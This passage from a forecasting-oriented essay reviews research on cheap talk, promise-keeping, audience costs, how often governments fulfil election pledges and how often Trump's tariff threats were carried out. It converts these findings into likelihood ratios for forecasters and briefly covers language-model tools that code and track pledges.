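With a bias of 4, a sender who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5, and many sent "5". When receivers got that message, the true number averaged 3.25. It was 1 in 44% of cases and 9 in only 5%. A receiver who believed the message and chose 5 would therefore earn about 70 points, and one who chose 3 instead would earn about 80. The exaggerated messages were useful to anyone who discounted them properly, but most receivers didn't. Receivers averaged 66 points, when they could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Students who played 31 rounds showed no clear sign of learning.

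*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects. But the excess honesty may not last when senders compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders addressed the same receiver and exaggerated more and more over time until communication broke down.

Senders might tell the truth because they dislike lying or because they expect to benefit from it. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate these explanations with 240 undergraduates in Hong Kong. In one of their games, the sender saw a colour, blue or green. If it was blue, both players did best when the receiver knew the colour. If it was green, the sender did best when the receiver was unsure and played safe. Senders could say "blue", "green" or "either blue or green". In theory, receivers should learn nothing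 from these messages and earn 50 points, but they averaged 57.6.

Senders who saw blue said so 93% of the time. Of those who saw green, 43% lied and 53% said "either blue or green". As a result, 92% of the "either" messages came from senders who had seen green, although the message itself ruled out neither color. In the last section, the company learned nothing from Sally's refusal to name the right task because she would have kept quiet whichever task it was. A non-answer is informative when one kind of speaker would gladly have given a straight answer. If a company would gain from confirming a launch date but declines to, a forecaster should lower the probability of a launch on that date.

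Most of the students played in teams of two and wrote to their teammates about what to do, which gave Lafky and colleagues a record of their reasoning. Most of those who told the truth were doing what would pay best, given how they expected receivers to react. The students also rolled dice on a computer and reported the result for money, with no other player involved. Honesty about the dice only weakly predicted honesty in the games. If this holds outside the laboratory, a politician's general truthfulness is a poor guide to whether they are bluffing in a negotiation.

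The same students also played a game about intentions. The sender and receiver each chose heads or tails, and the sender won if the choices matched, while the receiver won if they differed. Before playing, the sender announced a choice. Senders played heads 75% of the time after announcing heads and 73% of the time after announcing tails. The likelihood ratio of the announcement was about 1.03, almost exactly the 1 that theory predicts. Many threats are closer to this game than to the one with colours, because the speaker wants the target to believe them whether or not they are true. In most real disputes, though, the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, which leaves some room for a deal.

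### Promises that cost money to keep

Speakers who could gain by breaking a promise often keep it anyway. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who earned $16 on average. In the game, one player, Anna, decides whether to enter a partnership with another, Ben. If she stays out, each gets $5. If she goes in, Ben can take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 unless it comes up 1. If Anna gets nothing, she can't tell whether Ben took the $14 or rolled a 1. If Ben cares only about money, he will take the $14 even if he promised to roll.

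Without messages, 44% of the students in Ben's position cooperated by choosing to roll. When they could first send Anna a handwritten note, 67% did. When Anna could send the note instead, only 39% did, so it mattered that the message came from the person who would have to keep the promise. In a harder version, where staying out paid $7 each, notes from Ben raised the rate from 25% to 49%.

Among students who could send a note, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Of those who rolled, 73% had promised to, compared with 26% of those who did not roll, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. That is a large ratio for a non-binding promise from a stranger. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to remove any concern about what an outside observer might think, and found results statistically indistinguishable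 from the original.

### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt. The more strongly Ben thinks Anna expects him to cooperate, the guiltier he feels about taking the $14. If τ is the probability he thinks she assigns to his cooperating, and γ is his sensitivity to guilt, taking the $14 is worth 14 − 10γτ to him. He cooperates when that is below 10. With γ = 0.5, he cooperates only if he thinks she puts the probability above 80%. A promise that raises his estimate of her expectations from 70% to 85% would lead him to cooperate instead of taking the $14.

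Another possibility is that people like to keep their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated this motive from guilt about disappointing others' expectations. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged messages in pairs before a computer picked one of each pair to decide between keeping €14 and taking €10 and rolling the die. The computer then gave half the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partner, but the partners didn't know. If guilt about expectations were the motive, deciders should have honoured a stranger's promise as readily as their own. But 73% kept their own promises, while only 54% of the switched deciders who had made a promise honoured someone else's, though they thought their partners expected about the same in both cases.

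*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) added the same switch to the original game, with 226 students in Rome, and found a different result. Deciders who had made a promise kept it 74% of the time. When the computer moved them to a new partner, they cooperated 70% of the time if that partner had received a promise from someone else, and 59% of the time if the partner had received none. This favours the guilt explanation. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that Vanberg's students, who wrote back and forth before knowing who would decide, had made something like an informal agreement, which people may honour for its own sake.

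Other experiments are also split. In *Promises and expectations* (2017), Ederer and Stremitzer varied what recipients could expect and found that promisors responded to those expectations. *Promises, expectations & causation* (2019), by the Rome researchers and Francesco Passarelli, again supported Vanberg in a game close to his. The dispute matters to forecasters because governments inherit promises. If people mainly want to keep their own word, a new minister will feel little obligation to honour a predecessor's pledge. If they mainly dislike disappointing others, the minister will still feel some obligation to honour a pledge that many people have planned around.

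The three main experiments have very similar follow-through rates, but the promises in them differ greatly in their value as evidence. The table leaves out the switched pairs, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Experiment | Share who promised | Cooperated after promising | Cooperated without promising | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg | 53% | 79% | 33% | 2.9 |
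| Vanberg | 80% | 73% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues | 63% | 74% | 29% | 2.1 |

Vanberg's students kept their promises almost as often as the others. But so many of them promised, including most of those who later took the €14, that a promise did little to distinguish one student from another. Similarly, a pledge that every candidate makes does little to help forecasters tell the candidates apart.

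Listeners may also give too little weight to the absence of a promise. In the Rome experiment, recipients who had received a promise put the chance of cooperation at 63% on average, which matched the actual rate, counting the switched pairs. Recipients without a promise guessed about 54%, but only 41% of their partners cooperated.

Promises may reveal trustworthy people without making anyone more trustworthy. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues cite earlier work by Ismayilov and Potters that argues for this, and one of their own results fits it. Students who had chosen not to promise cooperated only 29% to 39% of the time, whatever their partner had been promised. Whether promises create trustworthiness or only reveal it makes no difference to the likelihood ratio of a voluntary promise, but it matters when journalists or negotiators extract the promise, since untrustworthy people can then make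 it too.

### Voters and empty threats

A leader who backs down from a public threat may be punished at home, a penalty known as an audience cost. Researchers can't measure this cost from past crises alone, because leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in opinion surveys. In one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Of those who read that the president had stayed out, 33% disapproved of his conduct, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat.

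Politicians expect such a reaction. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009) reports that in 2006 Tomz and three students gave nearly the same story to 47 British members of parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, against 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. The theory usually treats backing down as riskier for democratic leaders, but 32% of members thought a dictator was more likely to lose power after doing so, against 46% who chose a democratic leader. Some pointed out that dictators depend on looking strong and have nobody to share the blame with.

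Leaders can also break their word by using force after promising not to. *When presidents 'back in' to foreign conflicts, here's what happens* (2017), by Paul Poast, Michael McKoy, Jack Levy and Geoffrey Wallace, describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans. It found that presidents who "back out" of a threat lose 22% in approval. Presidents who "back in" to a war lose 12%, compared with presidents who threatened force from the start and used it. A promise to stay out of a war therefore seems to bind a president less than a threat to enter one. In April 2017 Trump launched missiles at a Syrian airfield after repeatedly promising to stay out of the conflict, and a few days later Poast and colleagues saw little drop in his approval. His administration had cited new intelligence, which their survey suggests softens the penalty.

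Part of the gap that Tomz measured may come from voters who dislike the threat itself, and would disapprove even if the president carried it out. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated this reaction from the penalty for inconsistency in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) by adding a scenario in which the president carried out the threat. They concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance depends on who the leader's supporters are. This matters for credibility because only the penalty for inconsistency gives a president a reason to follow through. He loses the approval of voters who dislike threats as soon as he makes one, and he can't recover it by going to war.

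A president who would lose approval by backing down from a threat still has reason to back down if he would lose more by fighting. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare the two losses. They ran two survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

### What historians find in real crises

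Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest example of an ultimatum, the democratic side backed down and voters didn't punish it. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

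Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs can't be observed when they work, because leaders avoid making threats that would lead them to incur those costs. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and historians can see what happens to them afterwards.

Leaders also usually keep their threats vague, warning of "grave consequences" without naming an action or a date. If they have to retreat, they can say that the opponent's move wasn't the one they had warned about or that circumstances have changed. Survey participants read in plain words that the president made a threat and broke it, while voters in real life get a less clear account along with the government's explanation. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could point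 to new information.

The surveys and the histories are compatible. Voters do dislike an obvious broken threat, but leaders usually keep their threats vague enough that breaking them isn't obvious. A clear military ultimatum is therefore unusual and deserves a high likelihood ratio. Earlier studies of crises, which Snyder and Borghard review, found that leaders who issued one almost always meant to fight. Trump's tariff threats are also specific, with a percentage and a date, but he can postpone a tariff far more easily than a general can recall an invasion.

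Forecasters should also check what the public wanted before the threat. In 1898 Britain published its tough diplomatic messages and then forced France to withdraw from Fashoda, on the Nile. Scholars have cited this as a case of a government tying its own hands, but the British public was already furious with France, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was more flexible than his voters. They would have punished him for giving way even if he had published nothing. In such a case public opinion is the main evidence, and the threat adds little.

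### From students to heads of state

The promises in these experiments cost their makers about $4 or €4 to keep. None of the studies shows whether three-quarters of people would still keep a promise if doing so could lose them an election. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that laboratory players are anonymous and rarely meet again because researchers try to remove the effects of reputation. Presidents face much bigger temptations but also have reputations to protect, so the laboratory rate could be too high or too low for them.

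Another reason not to apply the 79% to politics is that Ben decides within the hour and nothing can stop him from rolling the die. Even a president who makes a sincere promise may change course over the following months or be blocked by legislators or courts.

Governments and companies also make promises as groups. *Teams Promise but Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) compared individuals with two-person teams in trust games like Ben's. A pair of students is very different from a cabinet, but the result is a reason not to assume that an institution's promise is as reliable as a personal one.

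The hypothetical presidents in these experiments have no party, whereas real voters usually know whether they support the leader before they hear about the threat. People with firm views on the policy may also care little about consistency. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) reports a survey experiment on international agreements in which respondents who already had an opinion on the policy reacted weakly when they learned that it broke an agreement, while those without an opinion reacted more strongly.

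These surveys are even weaker evidence about chief executives, who answer to boards and investors. An investor who sells shares after a company abandons a launch may be reacting to the lost revenue, and might have sold even if the company had never announced a date.

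## How often governments keep election promises

Election promises are unusually easy to check because parties publish them in manifestos, and a few years later anyone can look up what the winners did. Political scientists have counted kept and broken pledges since the 1960s, but mostly one country at a time and using different definitions.

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, used one definition to track over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries. In an earlier manuscript of the article, which covered 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, parties that entered government at least partially fulfilled 59% of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547).

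### What counts as a pledge

Thomson and colleagues define a pledge as a party's commitment to one specific action or outcome, and require that researchers can clearly determine whether it happened. "We support" counts as much as "we will" if the support is unequivocal. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is not a pledge, despite its firm wording, because nobody could check it. Pledges defined this way are similar to a forecaster's resolvable questions, except that most have no deadline. The researchers in effect use the end of the government's time in office as the deadline.

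People don't always agree on which statements meet this definition. When nine researchers read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, they marked 99 statements as pledges between them, and the average agreement between pairs of researchers was 74%.

They agreed more on fulfilment, which they coded as full, partial or none. The specialist on each country collected laws, decrees and budget data for a sample of 40 pledges, and seven researchers rated them separately. On average, any two researchers gave the same rating 93% of the time. But all seven used the same evidence, so the test couldn't detect anything the specialist had missed.

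The studies of Italy and Spain recorded only whether a pledge was at least partly fulfilled, so the main analysis counts full and partial fulfilment together to keep all 12 countries. The rates below also combine the two.

### Single-party governments and coalitions

| Governing parties | Pledges at least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Sweden, single-party minority governments, 1994–2006 | 87% |
| United Kingdom, single-party majority governments, 1974–97 | 86% |
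| Canada, single-party minority government, 2004–06 | 72% |
| Sweden, majority coalition, 2006–10 | 68% |
| All 12 countries | 59% |

Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy had the lowest rates, and coalitions governed them for most of the period. American presidents' parties did about as well as the better coalitions. At the extremes, the British Conservatives kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's far-right Freedom Party got only 24% of its pledges enacted after it joined a coalition (Matthieß 2020, *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges*).

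Thomson and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. If a single-party majority government has an 80% chance of keeping a pledge, their estimates imply a chance of about 62% for the prime minister's party in an otherwise similar majority coalition, and about 47% for its junior partner. Within coalitions, the odds that a pledge was kept roughly doubled if another governing party had made a similar one. Control of the relevant ministry made no significant difference.

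Single-party governments without a parliamentary majority kept their election promises as often as those with one. This is surprising because minority governments need other parties' votes for every bill. Most were large parties near the political centre, so opponents on either side would have found it hard to unite against them. The Canadian government in the table lasted little more than a year.

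Economic growth helped governments keep their promises, because extra money makes both spending increases and tax cuts easier. Each extra percentage point of average growth multiplied the odds of fulfilment by about 1.12, enough to raise a pledge's chance of being kept from 60% to 63%. The effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at single-party governments. Parties that had never governed had about half the odds of keeping a pledge that parties already in office when they made it had.

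Part of the gap between single-party governments and coalitions comes from differences between countries. In the data, Britain had no coalitions, while Germany and the Netherlands had only coalitions. Within the same country, single-party governments still did better at keeping promises, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also controlled for who held the chief executive's post. Forecasters should be careful about predicting what a first coalition would do in a country that has always had single-party rule.

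*Policy as a bargaining outcome* (2026), a study of nine parliamentary democracies between 1974 and 2011, concludes that a coalition party's power to change the government explains pledge fulfilment better than its seats and ministries do. If so, a small party that could leave and govern with someone else may get more of its manifesto enacted than its size suggests.

Constraints from outside the government also affect how many promises it keeps. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, found that governing parties fulfil a smaller share of their pledges in countries with more globalised economies. Their main case is the British Conservatives' promise to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", which conflicted with EU free-movement rules and employers' need for foreign workers. According to *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national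 governments?*, parties in Quebec keep a smaller percentage of their pledges than Canada's federal parties do. Quebec's government shares money and legal powers with the federal government, and rivalry with it leads Quebec's parties, especially the nationalist ones, to promise too much.

### From fulfilment rates to a likelihood ratio

Some promised measures would have happened anyway, so a fulfilment rate doesn't show how far a promise should move a forecast. Parties that lose elections provide a rough comparison. Some of their pledges also become policy, because the winners promised the same thing, the measure was uncontroversial, or the government adopted a popular idea. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled.

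Suppose the base rate for the kind of measures parties put in manifestos is 45%, which is odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82. A governing party's pledge, at 59%, has odds of 59 to 41, or 1.44. Dividing 1.44 by 0.82 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is within the range from the laboratory promises.

This estimate is crude because it compares governments in 12 countries with oppositions in one. In Britain, governing parties fulfilled more of their pledges than elsewhere, and opposition parties fulfilled fewer. The table shows how much the ratio changes if the opposition's rate is 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

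| Governing parties' rate | Ratio if the opposition's rate is 45% | Ratio if the opposition's rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (all countries) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 86% (United Kingdom) | 7.5 | 14 |

Overlap between manifestos makes these ratios too low. If a third of the German opposition's pledges had also been government pledges, and the government had fulfilled 59% of those, the fulfillment rate for the rest would be 38%. The ratio would then rise from 1.8 to about 2.3.

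A bigger problem in the other direction is that parties promise what they want, and would pursue much of it anyway. The gap between winners and losers therefore reflects the winners' preferences as well as their promises. If a forecaster already knows that a party likes cutting taxes, its pledge to cut them should change the forecast by less than the gap suggests. We can't tell from the data how much less, because nobody coded the measures that governing parties wanted but left out of their manifestos.

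### Journalists' trackers

News organisations and fact-checkers count promises while a government is still in office, and their rules are different. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, tracks 75 promises from Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and it previously tracked promises by Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Trump in his first term. It rates outcomes, not intentions or effort. In August 2026, its *MAGA-Meter* listed 15 promises as kept, 3 as compromises, 3 as broken, 22 as stalled and 32 as in the works.

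In January, Trump told an audience, "I've kept all my promises, and much more." By August, PolitiFact counted 20% of the promises on its list as kept. Of the 21 promises on the same list that had a final rating, he had kept 15, or 71%. Including compromises raises that figure to 86%.

The 71% and the 86% are too optimistic as forecasts for the other 54 promises, because presidents can keep some promises at once, while it usually takes much longer to establish that a promise is broken. Trump pardoned the January 6 defendants on his first day, for example. Promises with short deadlines are an exception. Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees*, list as broken Trump's promise to end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours, which he had repeated dozens of times.

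The same pattern appears in Britain, where the charity Full Fact tracks the pledges of the Labour government elected in July 2024. In September 2025, its *Broken promises?* (2025) reported that 17 of 80 pledges had been achieved and one had not been kept. By November 2026, its *Government Tracker* covered 95 pledges, with 24 achieved and six not kept. Among pledges either achieved or not kept, the share achieved fell from 94% to 80% in about a year, although the additional pledges may explain some of the fall.

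Full Fact judges the government by the exact wording of each pledge. Its tracker rates Labour's promise to establish a National Wealth Fund as achieved, but its promise to capitalise the fund with £7.3 billion as not kept. A tracker that treated the two as one pledge would probably have called it a partial success. The choice of pledges also affects the results. Full Fact began with the things Labour had called its priorities, and warned that these might be what the party was always likely to do first.

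### How far to trust the 59%

Sceptics say that parties keep their promises because they choose easy ones, and this is partly true. Full Fact found that several Labour pledges were only to introduce a bill or hold a review, which is easy for a government with a large majority. Labour also promised two million extra NHS appointments a year in England and delivered more than that. But the number had risen by even more in the previous year, under the Conservatives, according to data that Full Fact obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A forecaster who ignored the pledge and extended the trend would have correctly predicted that Labour would meet its target.

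Thomson and colleagues give good reason to doubt that parties promise only what they expect to deliver. If they did, those heading for a coalition or a weak economy would promise less, and fulfilment rates would be much the same everywhere, but the rates differ a lot. Some parties also knowingly promise things they are unlikely to achieve, to please supporters or to have something to give up in negotiations. For example, Republican platforms regularly included a promise of a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress.

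The wording of pledges is probably a larger source of selection bias. Thomson and Schneider found that manifestos are vaguer in highly globalised countries, and that voters punish politicians less for breaking a vague pledge than a precise one. Researchers exclude statements that are too vague to test, so if parties are precise mainly where they feel confident, the 59% figure overstates how often they do the other things they talk about.

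Of the 8,547 pledges by governing parties, 755 were to keep things as they were, and the parties fulfilled 89% of these. Excluding them lowers the overall fulfillment rate only from 59% to 56%. The type of pledge matters more when forecasting a single one, because a promise not to raise a tax is very different from a promise to cut it. Governments sometimes break even pledges of inaction under pressure, as Labour did with its promise not to increase National Insurance.

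Partial credit is a more serious problem for forecasters. Under the comparative coding, a party that promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% but cuts it only to 17.5% has partly fulfilled its pledge. A market on whether the rate will be 15% would resolve to "no". Trump promised to end taxes on Social Security benefits, but his 2025 law instead gave people over 65 a large temporary tax break. Sherman and Jacobson report this as a compromise. It would count towards a rate like the 59%, but anyone who bet that the tax would be abolished would have lost.

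The totals also give every pledge the same weight. The political scientist Philip Cowley, in *The Professor Will See You Now*, gives the example of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto, whose 258 pledges included both leaving the EU and requiring schools to have a single point of contact with mental health services. Theresa May's government, which had no majority, implemented 69% of them. Mellon (2021), in *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, used a survey experiment to measure how central the public thought each promise was, and weighting the pledges by centrality reduced the rate to 48%. The four pledges that the public ranked highest were leaving the EU, leaving its single market, leaving its customs union and cutting annual net immigration below 100,000. The government had achieved none of the four when that parliament ended in 2019.

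This is one manifesto from a very unusual parliament, so the drop of 21 points may not be typical. But forecasting questions are mostly about prominent promises, so the weighted figure is probably the better guide. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and the single market and customs union at the end of that year. Three of the four failures were promises the next Conservative government kept late.

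Two further choices make the 59% slightly higher than a forecaster should expect on election day. Thomson and colleagues left out governments that lasted less than 12 months, which a forecaster can't identify in advance. Their figure also covers only parties that entered office. If a party has an even chance of entering office, and its pledges have a 59% chance of being fulfilled if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't, the forecast before the election is 52%.

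### Why voters think politicians break their word

Most people would guess far less than 59%. In an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more respondents disagreed than agreed in 31 of 33 countries that elected representatives try to keep their promises. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Campaign and Coalition Promises* (2018) reports that only 11% of German voters thought the governing parties had enacted all or a large part of what they promised. Naurin, Royed and Thomson (2019), in *Party Mandates and Democracy*, conclude that the public is wrong and parties mostly don't break their promises.

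The weighted figures suggest the public is only partly wrong. Voters remember that immigration didn't fall, but few heard about the school mental health contacts. Cowley suspects public perceptions would be even worse than 48%, because people don't notice small successes. Voters may also count broad assurances that the researchers exclude as untestable, and judge the government by whether life improved.

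Excuses only sometimes help politicians who break promises. In a survey experiment in the United States, Thomson and Schneider told some respondents about the international constraints that had made a promise hard to keep, but these respondents still punished the politician for breaking it. In *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments* (2025), Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues ran similar experiments in Finland and Germany, where voters are used to coalitions, and found that voters were more forgiving when a coalition had created the obstacle. If voters there excuse broken pledges, coalition parties have less incentive to avoid overpromising, which gives forecasters another reason to trust their pledges less.

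A related complaint is that elections change little. Cowley quotes the political scientist Richard Rose, who wrote that policymakers are "heirs before they are choosers". A party can implement most of its manifesto and still leave most public policy unchanged, because manifestos cover only a small part of what governments do.

### Language models as pledge coders

Reading thousands of manifesto pages by hand is slow, and attempts to automate it have had mixed results. In *An Agenda for Comparative Research on Electoral Pledges*, Naurin, Thomson and colleagues judged that earlier efforts to detect pledges by machine had "largely failed" because the machines lacked context. More recent work has done better on a narrower task. For *Why all these promises?*, Vestergaard (2025) had people code 65,630 manifesto sentences, trained a language model on a large part of them, and used it to code 330,850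 sentences from 11 countries.

Vestergaard's model identifies commitments, statements in which a party takes a high degree of responsibility for a future policy. The share of commitments has risen over four decades. Mainstream parties make more of them than niche parties, and a party uses them more heavily on an issue when it starts giving that issue more attention. Vestergaard reads commitments as costly signals because voters punish parties that break them. But parties also seem to use firm language to make up for a weak record on an issue. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat "we will" as proof that a policy is a priority, especially when the party has only recently started talking about it.

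Checking whether a pledge was kept is harder, because the evidence is spread over years and many documents. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for news about a pledge and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to arrange relevant events in a timeline. Two Full Fact journalists tested it on 68 Labour pledges in the summer of 2025. About 76% of the events it selected were useful, and it selected 55% of the useful events among the 513 they checked. One alert concerned a High Court ruling on school fees that had received little press coverage. Much stronger models are now available, so such systems can now do at least this well.

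Automated coding also forces researchers to define fulfilment more exactly. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system that classifies Greek political promises as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. The "deferred" category exists because Greek laws often leave their implementation to later ministerial acts, which ministers may never issue. Someone who checked only the parliamentary vote would count such a promise as kept.

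### Using the rates for a dated question

Pledge studies measure what happens over a whole term, but most forecasting questions have a nearer deadline. For example, Labour promised to ban trail hunting, in which hounds follow a scent laid in advance. Full Fact rated the pledge as in progress in its latest update, from May 2026. A forecaster in early December 2026 might want the probability that the ban will be law by the end of 2027.

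The nearest reference class is British single-party majority governments, which fulfilled 86% of their pledges. If this parliament lasts five years and governments keep their promises at a steady pace, Labour would have kept about 42% of its pledges after 29 months, would keep another 44% later, and would never keep the remaining 14%. The trail hunting pledge is among the 58% still outstanding, so its chance of being fulfilled by the end of the term is 44 in 58, or about 76%. Labour would keep only 19% of its pledges between month 29 and the end of 2027, so the chance of fulfilment by then is 19 in 58, or about 32%. The earlier deadline lowers the forecast, and the calculation doesn't assume that Labour is insincere.

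The assumption of a steady pace is probably too generous. In November, Full Fact rated only 25% of the pledges it tracks as achieved, though it does not count partial fulfilment. But a ban, unlike a migration target, is within the government's own power, and it needs little money. Forecasters should give such pledges more weight than promised outcomes such as growth or lower prices.

From here the forecaster should rely mainly on what the government does. The forecast should rise well above 32% if a bill has a date for its final vote, and fall well below it if there is no bill by the summer of 2027. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, has said he will work to the 2024 manifesto, so the change of prime minister matters less than it might seem to. His statement was easy to make, but he would have had little reason to make it if he planned to drop much of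 the programme.

The 86% figure can't be applied to threats, which the speaker may hope never to carry out, or to company commitments, which no election forces anyone to review. Like the follow-through rate for tariff threats, it already takes into account that the promise was made, so the promise is not a reason to raise the estimate further.

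## How often threats and international commitments are carried out

Governments often hope they won't have to carry out a threat, which makes threats harder to count than election pledges. Donald Trump's tariff threats are a good place to start because he has made many, most included a percentage, and official tariff schedules show what followed.

### Trump's tariff threats

Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 cases, from Trump's election in November 2024 to late January 2026, in which he threatened a tariff or his administration opened a new trade investigation. He followed through in about a quarter of them (roughly 12) and had withdrawn or not yet imposed the tariff in about 43% (roughly 21) (Bloomberg, 2026). The other 16 or so had some status in between, such as an investigation still under way.

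These categories are rough. Pending threats, unlike withdrawn ones, may still be carried out, so the rate can rise without any new threats. An investigation is also more than a threat, since US officials must complete one before they can use certain tariff laws. *A Year After 'Liberation Day,' Experts Review the Costs of Trump's Tariffs*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains that one such law, Section 301, also requires them to take public comments and negotiate with the other country. In March 2026, shortly after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, the US trade representative's office opened about 16 Section 301 investigations into major trading partners, and 60 more the next day over forced labour.

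Trump mostly walked back his most attention-grabbing threats, which were usually the ones that would have raised average US tariffs drastically or endangered the trade truce with China. How often he followed through also changed over time. Most of the cases that led to a full tariff or an investigation date from February to September 2025, and he made fewer threats late in the year as worries about the cost of living hurt him in the polls.

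Kalemli-Özcan, Soylu and Yıldırım (2026) later used a different counting rule in *Tariff Uncertainty and the U.S. Dollar*. Their database, TiRADE, covers every US tariff rate that Trump or his administration stated in speeches, social media posts and legal orders between January 2025 and May 2026. They grouped the statements into 177 events: 58 tariff increases that took effect (33%) and 119 changes that Trump or his officials threatened or announced but did not implement. The 33% is only an approximate follow-through rate, because some increases may have come without an earlier threat, and a threat that Trump repeated a month later may count twice. Still, the results of the two counts are fairly close.

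The database supports Bloomberg's finding about extreme threats. Of 25 stated rates of 200% or more, only two became law: a tariff on Russian aluminium and a flat $200 duty on small parcels, which isn't a percentage. The 25 aren't all separate threats, though, since several come from Trump's accounts of threatening India and Pakistan with tariffs over their conflict. By October 2026 TiRADE held nearly 750 stated rates, and only about a third of its source records were executive orders, according to the Watson School's *Global Linkages Lab launches TiRADE, a free database of US tariff statements*.

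Firm wording did not make a threat reliable, and exact dates did not help much. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs, "effective immediately", on countries that trade with Iran, but he had not followed up when the Institute of Geoeconomics published *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?* TiRADE includes a later order on Iran that authorises such tariffs without naming a rate. In September 2025 Trump wrote that a 100% tariff on branded medicines would start on 1 October, but he signed no order that day, and the tariff was still not in place at the end of the year. *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) lists this and several similar cases.

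Trump's tariff threats were a good guide to the direction of policy but a poor guide to the rate on any particular product. The average US tariff rose from 2.4% at the start of 2025 to 16.9% in early February 2026, before the Supreme Court's ruling, according to a World Trade Organization and International Monetary Fund tracker that Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues use. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Tariffs Do Bite But Unrealized Threats Are Stacking Up* (2026) notes that Trump has imposed more tariffs than any president in at least a century. A forecaster who heard that he carries out a quarter of his threats, and concluded that tariffs would hardly change, would have been badly wrong.

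### Tariffs smaller than announced

Even when Trump acts, he usually does less than he announced. On 2 April 2025 he announced tariffs that took the average rate to 22.5%, and a week later he paused most of them for 90 days. Tax Foundation researchers compared the rates he announced that April under emergency powers with those in force in November. The rate for China had fallen from 145% to 20%, and the rates for most other trading partners had also fallen, though Canada, India and Brazil faced higher rates than he had threatened in April.

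The date of the comparison matters a lot here. US duties on Chinese goods exceeded 100% for about a month, until the two governments agreed a truce in mid-May. A forecaster asked in early April whether the rate would be above 100% should have said yes for 1 May and no for 1 November.

Exemptions reduce the effect further. In *Mind the Gap*, the Federal Reserve economists Eck, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found that the duties importers owe imply a lower average rate than the announced policies do. The trade specialist William Reinsch writes in *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the tariffs on Brazil came with so many exceptions that their effect will be small. He adds that the 50% tariffs on Canada, which were about to take effect when he wrote, cover less than 5% of Canadian imports. A tally of threats would probably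 count both as carried out, but a forecaster estimating tariff revenue or the average tariff rate would need to adjust much less than the headline rates suggest.

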